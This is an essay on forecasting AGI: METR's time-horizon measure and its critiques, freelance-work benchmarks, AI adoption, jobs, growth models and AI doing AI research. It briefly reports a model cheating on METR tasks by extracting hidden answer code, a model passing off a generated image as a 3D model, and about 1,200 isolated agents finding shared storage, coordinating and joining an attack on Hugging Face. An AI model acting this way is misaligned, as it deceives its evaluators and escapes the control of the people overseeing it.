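The same achievement can more than double a forecaster's probability that a route leads to AGI or leave it unchanged, depending on how surprising the achievement would be if the route were a dead end. Deep Blue's victory would not have been surprising at all if search were a dead end for general intelligence, because chess programs had improved for decades as computers got faster and would have kept improving either way.

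AlphaGo surprised many experts, who had expected it to take another decade for a program to beat a top Go player. Their surprise makes AlphaGo seem like stronger evidence of progress toward AGI than it is, because they were surprised by progress in Go. A method could be far better at board games than anyone expected and still not lead to AGI.

"Dead end" can also cover several hypotheses. One kind of sceptic thinks that language models only recombine known techniques, and would have given OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof perhaps a 2% chance. Another thinks that the current method works wherever a computer can check the answer and fails elsewhere, and might have given the proof an 80% chance. If our forecaster had divided the 70% for a dead end equally between these two views, the proof would raise the probability that the route leads to AGI from 30% to about 48%. The probability of the first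 sceptic's view would fall from 35% to 1%, but that of the second would rise from 35% to 50%. Success at work that no computer can check would do much more than another famous theorem to separate the two remaining views.

By the same arithmetic, forecasters also have to count failures. A forecaster who would go from 30% to 39% if the milestone arrived on time has to drop to about 10% if it didn't. People who pick a milestone after the fact never have to count a failure. They have hundreds of benchmarks and open problems to choose from, and something impressive will happen in most years on almost any route, so *q* for "there was a breakthrough this year" is close to 100%.

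### METR's measure of task length

A series of measurements can support a claim about the distance to AGI better than a single success can. The most influential series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure it uses, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

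METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, a program scores them, and METR's staff review any that look like cheating. Finally METR fits a curve for each model:

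probability of success = σ(*a* − *b* × log of human time)

As in item response theory, σ turns any number into a probability. Here *a* reflects the model's overall strength, and *b* measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which the expression in brackets equals zero.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and agents usually finish much faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of a newcomer to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

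METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using more long tasks, and put the doubling time over the whole period at 196 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, so the doubling time has fallen from seven or eight months to under four. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing spending and can no longer grow so fast.

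By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results where the work requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

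Models improved even on these tasks. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. These results are directly relevant to the second sceptic's view that the method works only where a computer can check the answer, because they show a real gap between the two kinds of work and some progress on the harder kind. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

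### How well the trend holds up

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, pointed out that METR treats its human times as exact, although some come from very few people. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth is therefore better established than any particular model's horizon. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

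A more serious problem is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Part of the apparent progress came from models crossing this easy range, so Lewis's complaint about scales applies even to a measure in hours and minutes.

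Cheating also affects the scores. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended so heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating that the number meant little on its own.

Test tasks also differ from real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people widely share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, and that critics call its tasks unrealistic. METR largely agrees about the tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes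 that had passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests.

Evidence from inside companies supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well agents did the work of OpenAI's employees. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one category. The research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

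In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated METR's horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, and critics told him that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect system would never reach 80%.

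If Naam's ratio is right and both horizons grow at the same rate, real work lags the benchmark by about five doublings, or less than two years at one doubling every four months. Naam also says that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That would matter more, because the gap would keep widening. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, but if the two horizons have really diverged, it is a better guide to useful work than six years of results on tidy tasks.

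### What a higher standard of reliability costs

METR's headline time horizon is for 50% success, a rate few employers would accept. Huxiu gives Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. METR's list of horizons can't confirm this because it ends in May 2026 and Astra came out in September. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in April, so Huxiu may have attached an older model's result to Astra. Whichever model they belong to, the figures illustrate how much shorter the horizon becomes when a higher success rate is required.

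The odds of success are 1 to 1 at a 50% success rate and 4 to 1 at 80%. On this curve, the odds quadruple each time the task becomes about 10.3 times shorter. Reaching 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, takes 3.3 quadruplings, so the task has to be about 2,300 times shorter than 12 hours.

| Success rate | Task length on the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours (reported) |
| 80% | 70 minutes (reported) |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
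| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | about 20 seconds |

The 20-second figure is too speculative to quote as a finding, because it lies far outside the two points that produced it and depends on the curve keeping its shape. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in fifty were broken, a flawless system would score only 98%.

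The drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes doesn't depend on that extrapolation and is large enough to change what the model is good for. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher levels. If so, a stricter requirement mainly delays when models meet it. Raising the horizon at 99% from 20 seconds to 12 hours would take about 11 doublings, which is nearly four years if each takes four months and about six and a half years if each takes seven.

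Someone who uses the trend to predict AGI must also say what horizon would count as AGI, at what success rate and on which work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The horizon on its chart could pass a month or a year while the horizon for some other necessary kind of work was still a few minutes.

### The record of AI forecasts

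Most forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 were close. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was also about right.

The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. On OSWorld, a computer-use test, forecasters had expected a best score of 60%, but the actual best was 66.3%, later corrected to 72.6%.

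Extrapolating a trend has not always produced accurate predictions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its authors had used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra reached it in September.

In each of these misses, progress was faster than expected, which is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that a particular test will stay difficult for years. The record is weaker evidence about AGI, because FrontierMath consists of problems whose answers a computer can check, and progress has been fastest on that kind of work. A forecaster could have predicted FrontierMath results almost exactly and still been badly wrong about how well models would design evaluations.

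The misses may not be independent either. If reinforcement learning worked better than forecasters expected, that could explain the errors on both hacking and computer use, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Over a longer period, forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Simon was thirty years too early about chess, and Bar-Hillel thought that no program would ever understand the sentence about the pen.

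## From capability to effects on work and the economy

Knowing exactly what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 wouldn't be enough to predict wages or growth. Before an AI that passes a bookkeeping test can affect the whole economy, it has to keep real books well enough that a client would pay for the work, and firms have to use it. That use then has to raise output per worker or change how many people firms employ, on a large enough scale. The evidence is strongest for the early steps and gets weaker for the later ones.

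### Professional tasks and whole projects

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether AI can produce the kinds of documents, spreadsheets and presentations that professionals do. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations and draw on work supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees each task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by a model. In an updated set of results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

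*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure. It tested whether AI agents could complete entire freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for the company's newest model.

To build the index, Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that required physical work, such as local photography, or a long wait for results, such as improving a site's search ranking. They also dropped back-end software because judges couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. They hired 358 experienced freelancers to supply past projects and added some work from other sources. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects in 23 Upwork categories, including game development, architecture,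 product design and video. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median cost was $200. The averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, with three people voting on each project. Two judges who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure doesn't show that the evaluators judge reliably. Agreement will be a better test now that models succeed more often.

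| Model | Date | Projects completed | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | not listed |
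| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | not listed |

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and a better harness. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July conditions, which gave each model up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The November scores come from Anthropic, whose table refers readers to a separate document for the method. The rise from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 is easier to interpret than the rise since 2025 because both figures appear in that table. It is also far too large to be luck, since with 240 projects chance might move a score of 41% by about six points either way.

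An AI system's score can depend heavily on who judges its work. In July the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its judgments of older AI models agreed with people's. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D. Its picture of the room looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws.

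The results of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can both be accurate, because the two benchmarks measure different amounts of a job. Mazeika and colleagues see GDPval's results as a sign that AI can help with tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. A freelancer delivering a complete animated advertisement also needs to edit video, match it to a voiceover and notice when something looks wrong. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to the fact that each team assembled its own tasks.

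On the Remote Labor Index, models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, so project length doesn't explain the difference. METR's time horizon, which treats tasks that take people longer as harder, therefore fits the data badly. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music.

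A model that completes 41% of projects may save a client much less than 41% of the cost, because the client doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed. Suppose an attempt by the AI costs $50, checking it costs $30, and the client hires a freelancer at full price if the attempt fails. For a project that a freelancer would do for $200, the average cost is $80 plus 59% of $200, or $198, a saving of 1%. For a $633 project, the average cost is about $453, a saving of 28%. A cheap and reliable way to detect failures would be worth a lot to this client, even if the model completed no more projects.

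The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, and an employee's job is rarely a series of self-contained briefs. But its standard is strict in that it includes only projects a professional had completed successfully, so a second freelancer with the same brief would probably not score 100% either.

### How much of this ability firms use

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) estimates how much time chatbots could save on 18,796 tasks that the US Department of Labor uses to describe occupations. For each task, an AI simulated a worker using a chatbot and listed the minutes saved at each step. In 47% of occupations, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks. But for 79% of the tasks with large potential savings, few people were using Anthropic's Claude.

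The estimate of potential comes from a simulation, and some workers who don't use Claude use ChatGPT instead, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, other data also show shallow use. Somerstep and colleagues matched about 790,000 work-related chats to the same official list of tasks and found that people used AI for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. Anthropic's usage data put the figure at about 4%. The chats came from a free service and include some with very old models, so neither number describes late 2026 exactly.

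Wan and colleagues found that, apart from obvious limits such as being unable to do physical tasks, the main obstacles for chatbots were privacy rules and companies' private software. For example, a bank's lawyer may have an excellent model but be unable to show it the contract. A different agreement with the supplier might remove that obstacle, but a better model would not.

### What happens when people use it

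To measure the effect of AI on productivity, researchers have to compare similar work with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) made this comparison in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers recruited by METR. They worked on projects they had known for an average of five years, and each of the 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

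The result was a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, but it is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because programmers kept tasks out of the experiment when they expected AI to speed them up.

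METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also notes that many programmers now run several agents at once, which makes time savings harder to measure. If someone starts three agents together and each takes two hours, timing each task separately shows no gain, even though three tasks are finished in the time of one. METR (2026) has since tried a survey that asks separately how much faster AI makes people and how much more value they produce. The two answers can differ widely. For example, someone might use AI to build ten small tools in a day that would otherwise have taken a month, but they would never have spent a month on them. METR considers such surveys useful but flawed, because people find it hard to answer complex questions about quantities accurately.

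Experiments with short tasks show larger benefits. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. Some worked alone, and the rest could use one of 13 language models. Each acceptable answer earned $15, with another $15 for high quality. Participants with AI earned 81% more per minute in basic pay and 146% more with bonuses included, because their work was better as well as faster.

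Merali also compared newer models with older ones and found that each year of progress cut the time for a task by about 8%. The quality of people's work did not improve with better models, although the quality of the models' unaided work did. Merali suggests that people stop once the result is good enough. Predictions based only on tests of a model working alone could therefore overestimate how much the final product will improve.

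The gains were concentrated in analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a project chart and emailing it, AI added $0.34 a minute to total pay, compared with $1.58 on the other tasks. The smaller figure could be due to chance. Participants used a plain chatbot that couldn't operate the software. An agent such as Astra might do far better, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

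The different results are less contradictory than they look, because the workers differed in how much they knew that the AI didn't. An outsider with a 26-minute assignment has little such knowledge, while a programmer with five years on a project has a great deal and must spend time explaining it to the AI or correcting its mistakes. Most employees are somewhere between the two.

### Jobs so far

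When AI speeds up work, the effect on jobs depends partly on how much demand grows. Suppose AI lets translators work twice as fast and halves the price of a translation. If customers then order twice as many, the number of translators stays the same. If they order 50% more, a quarter of the jobs disappear. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds that some occupations may survive even if AI can do most of their tasks, because customers want to deal with a person or an institution needs somebody to hold responsible.

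Freelance markets should show effects early, since a client can stop hiring without firing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Education, job history and ratings also became about 8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

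*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what they pay freelancers on Upwork to do. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of the job postings, and between early 2023 and early 2025 postings for it fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of replacement, in which heavy ChatGPT use goes with less hiring and light use with more, but chance alone might produce a fit in about half of the cases. Projects that involved AI had budgets about 52% higher than similar projects that didn't.

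Chin and her colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have reasons to prefer findings that AI does little harm to jobs. They present their comparison as descriptive, and it can't show that ChatGPT caused the decline in writing work. But it is consistent with Siddiq and Zhang's finding that demand fell in categories of work exposed to AI without collapsing, and writing is where one would expect AI to replace workers first.

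Upwork is a tiny part of the labour market, and the best records of ordinary employment date from when earlier models were in use. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll data and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. It found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

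These results are compatible if firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, since that would barely affect the average worker. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies could also explain some of the American decline, although the researchers compared workers within the same firms to reduce the influence of such factors. As of October 2026, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) still reported no big effects on overall employment, only leaner start-ups, fewer layers of management, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. Imas, Koh and Legg work at Google DeepMind, and their summary interprets other people's research. A decline limited to young workers in a few occupations would be easy to miss in overall employment.

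### Why large savings on tasks can add up to little

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated the effect on the whole economy with a short multiplication:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saved on those tasks

If AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 30%, and bookkeeping is 2% of the economy, the economy gains 0.6%. Someone who sees AI finish a task in half the time can easily forget how small a part of the economy that task is.

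Acemoglu judged that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of these within ten years. Experiments available at the time suggested that AI saved 27% of labour costs. Since labour is only a little over half the cost of the tasks, that meant about 14.4% of the total cost. So the gain was:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or about 0.7% over ten years

Extra investment would raise this somewhat, and Wan and colleagues report that he forecasts a GDP rise of roughly 0.9% to 1.6% over the decade.

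The method remains useful, but all three inputs need updating. Wan and colleagues estimate that AI could bring large savings on at least half of the tasks in nearly half of occupations, which suggests that it could affect well over 20% of tasks. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, in which many uses were too expensive to be worthwhile, but capable models are getting cheaper to run. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per word fragment than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic, and completes more than twice as many freelance projects. The savings on each task also depend on the model, and Acemoglu had only experiments with early chatbots to estimate them from.

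If AI could affect half of all tasks, half of those uses were profitable, and the average saving were 30% of total cost, the same multiplication would give 7.5%, about eleven times Acemoglu's figure. Merali added continued improvements in models to Acemoglu's framework and got about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. That would be a major change for the United States, but far short of explosive growth. Merali's estimate also assumes that the 8% annual saving continues, that running models costs little, and that results from 26-minute tasks carry over to whole jobs.

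Acemoglu's calculation was not meant for very large changes. It leaves out new products and treats each task's share of the economy as fixed. If AI made bookkeeping nearly free, bookkeeping would become a much smaller share of spending, and the work that remained expensive would matter more. Further improvements in bookkeeping would then do very little for the economy.

### When no bottleneck remains

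Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, all of it necessary. If AI does some of it instantly at no cost, people can spend all their time on the rest.

| Share of the work that AI does | Most that output per worker can rise |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | human work sets no limit |

Raising the share of people's tasks that AI does from 20% to 50% adds less than one unit of output per worker, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten. This helps to explain how AI could do an impressive share of tasks for years with little economic effect and then have a very large one.

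The last row is the basis for forecasts of explosive growth. In most growth models, adding machines brings smaller and smaller benefits because there are only so many people to operate them. If AI and robots can do every necessary task, including making more AI and robots, that limit disappears. The stock of machines then grows at this rate:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share that wears out

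If each dollar of machines produced $0.40 a year, owners reinvested half of that, and 8% of the machines wore out each year, the economy would grow by 12% a year. It would keep growing at that rate as it got larger, even without new inventions. Wan and colleagues cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could enable sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year. Growth could be faster still if AI also speeds up research.

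Wages are much harder to predict. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages can keep rising if there are always some tasks machines can't yet do, but that wages collapse if machines eventually do everything, even though output grows rapidly.

Acemoglu's method and these models therefore disagree less about economics than about what AI will be able to do. But the explosive models also require AI to do literally every task, including physical work. People may insist on human carers or judges, and a robot factory still needs land, metal, electricity and permits, so any of these could become the new bottleneck. However, the table shows that dramatic change doesn't require full automation. A tenfold rise in output per worker over twenty years would mean growth of about 12% a year.

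### "Every task" and "every occupation"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents by Katja Grace and colleagues, put machines doing every task at 2047 but the full automation of labour at 2116. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. For occupations, respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would use the machines, and to set aside jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. A psychological explanation is more likely. Respondents may have thought of a list of separate skills when they read "every task", but of surgeons and plumbers, with all the awkward parts of their work, when they read "every occupation".

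The gap was much smaller for the earliest plausible dates. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. Both median dates had moved a long way since the previous year's survey, when they were 2060 and 2164. A journalist who treats the two questions as the same can therefore shift the date in a headline about "AI experts" by decades. A forecast used in a growth model needs to cover all necessary work, including physical work.

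### Whether AGI would be an economic milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that the arrival of AGI would mark a turning point. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts it with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and changed the balance of power at once. They argue that no capability threshold for AI would have such immediate effects, because a general-purpose technology changes the economy only as people find uses for it, build products around it and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to get large benefits from electricity because they first had to replace a central steam engine with many small motors and rearrange the whole building.

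This leaves two unsatisfying ways to define AGI, by capability or by effects. A system may meet a capability definition with little immediate effect on the economy. If we define AGI by its effects, we could recognise it only years later, as historians recognise the Industrial Revolution, and the label would be useless as a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor add that businesses and governments would have nothing specific to do in response to a declaration of AGI.

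The shallow use of today's models supports their argument, and so does the lack of any abrupt change in the economy since September, when OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. But three months is a short test, and critics mostly dispute what the argument predicts for more capable systems.

One objection is that AGI could do much of the reorganising itself, whereas factory owners had to redesign their own buildings to suit electric motors. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted agents that would join a company like a remote employee and so require fewer changes to how it works than a chatbot does. He thought firms might still be struggling to fit older models into their work when such agents arrived, so the economic value of AI would jump. Brockman makes a similar argument for agents that use ordinary screens and keyboards.

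AI agents would remove some delays, since they can connect two databases overnight, but they can't make a hospital's ethics committee meet sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly is therefore strongest for heavily regulated work and jobs where mistakes are dangerous. It is weaker for software and design, where a customer can inspect a result the same day.

A second objection is that change can happen without existing firms adopting AI, if new firms built around it can take their customers. In that case the speed of change depends on competition, and an old firm's reluctance to reorganise may make it fail sooner. Imas and colleagues have a mathematical model in which this happens.

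### Competence and coordination

They argue that economists and AI researchers have paid too much attention to what a single system can do. Companies do most of the world's work, and a company's success depends on how well its members work together. So they distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how well a group functions as it grows.

In the paper's main example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, which is low if either average is low. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 4 for both skills has a competence of 4, which is more than twice that of any single worker but less than the team's.

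Larger firms can divide work more finely, but people also lose more time to meetings and misunderstandings. With the numbers in the example, the best size for a firm is:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

A coordination score of 0.75, typical for the human specialists, gives a best size of 6. A score of 0.9 gives about 17, and 0.99 gives 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because each additional member makes everyone more productive.

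Greater competence raises a firm's output without changing its best size. So in Imas and colleagues' example, AI firms remain small, with about seven copies each, even when the AI has superhuman skill at both tasks. People still find work, although at far lower wages. If coordination reaches 1 instead, one giant AI firm with modest task skills takes over the largest market. Imas and colleagues therefore think AI might surpass people on many tests without transforming the economy, and then transform it after an improvement that ordinary tests don't measure.

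The model also shows how jobs could disappear gradually or suddenly. In one version, firms employ both people and AI, and replace their specialists a few at a time as the AI becomes more competent. In the other, human-only firms compete with AI firms. The AI's task skills stay at 4, below those of a balanced human team, while its coordination slowly improves. When its coordination score reaches about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once, with no earlier decline in employment.

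Imas and colleagues stress that this is not a forecast. They admit that the formula for output is somewhat ad hoc, and nobody has measured coordination on the scale they use, so we can't say whether current AI is at 0.6 or 0.95. The example also assumes that firms can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price and that new firms can enter freely, which is far from true in medicine or banking. The model does establish that high individual competence is consistent with small economic effects, even without slow or irrational managers.

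The cited evidence that AI coordinates poorly today comes from studies in which groups of language models failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, often because the agents lost information when passing work to one another. Those studies used models from 2025 or earlier. More recent support comes from Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in September that cooperation among agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs and that the rest came from single agents working for longer.

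The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area, used it as a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents acted on false beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. The agents weren't doing what their employer wanted, but hundreds of them had organised around a common goal without a manager, which is much of what coordination means in the model.

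## From capability to faster AI progress

AI systems that are good at AI research could help build better AI systems. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in steps. An AI as intelligent as people will eventually lead to one more intelligent than any person. That AI will be better than we are at designing AI, and after enough rounds the result will be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Chalmers allowed that something might stop the process, such as a war or a decision not to continue.

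The argument depends on four claims: AI can do research tasks, doing them speeds up research as a whole, that speed-up leads to further speed-ups, and the process continues long enough to matter.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index in September, which the Chinese news site IT之家 describes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a high-level request while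 people supervised, and Claude did none of the work entirely without people.

Claude also did the rating, so the 26% needs an outside check. But a rapid rise is plausible, because OpenAI saw one too. Before June, agents in its research division ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. This measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed needed at least one human intervention.

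Agents do best when someone has already set the goal and decided how to score the results. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

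In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on safety research. The agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained for, to long conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help.

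This is strong evidence that AI can do research on a problem that someone has already identified and built benchmarks for. It is weaker evidence about the largest models. In an earlier Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of a performance gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% of it, but the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

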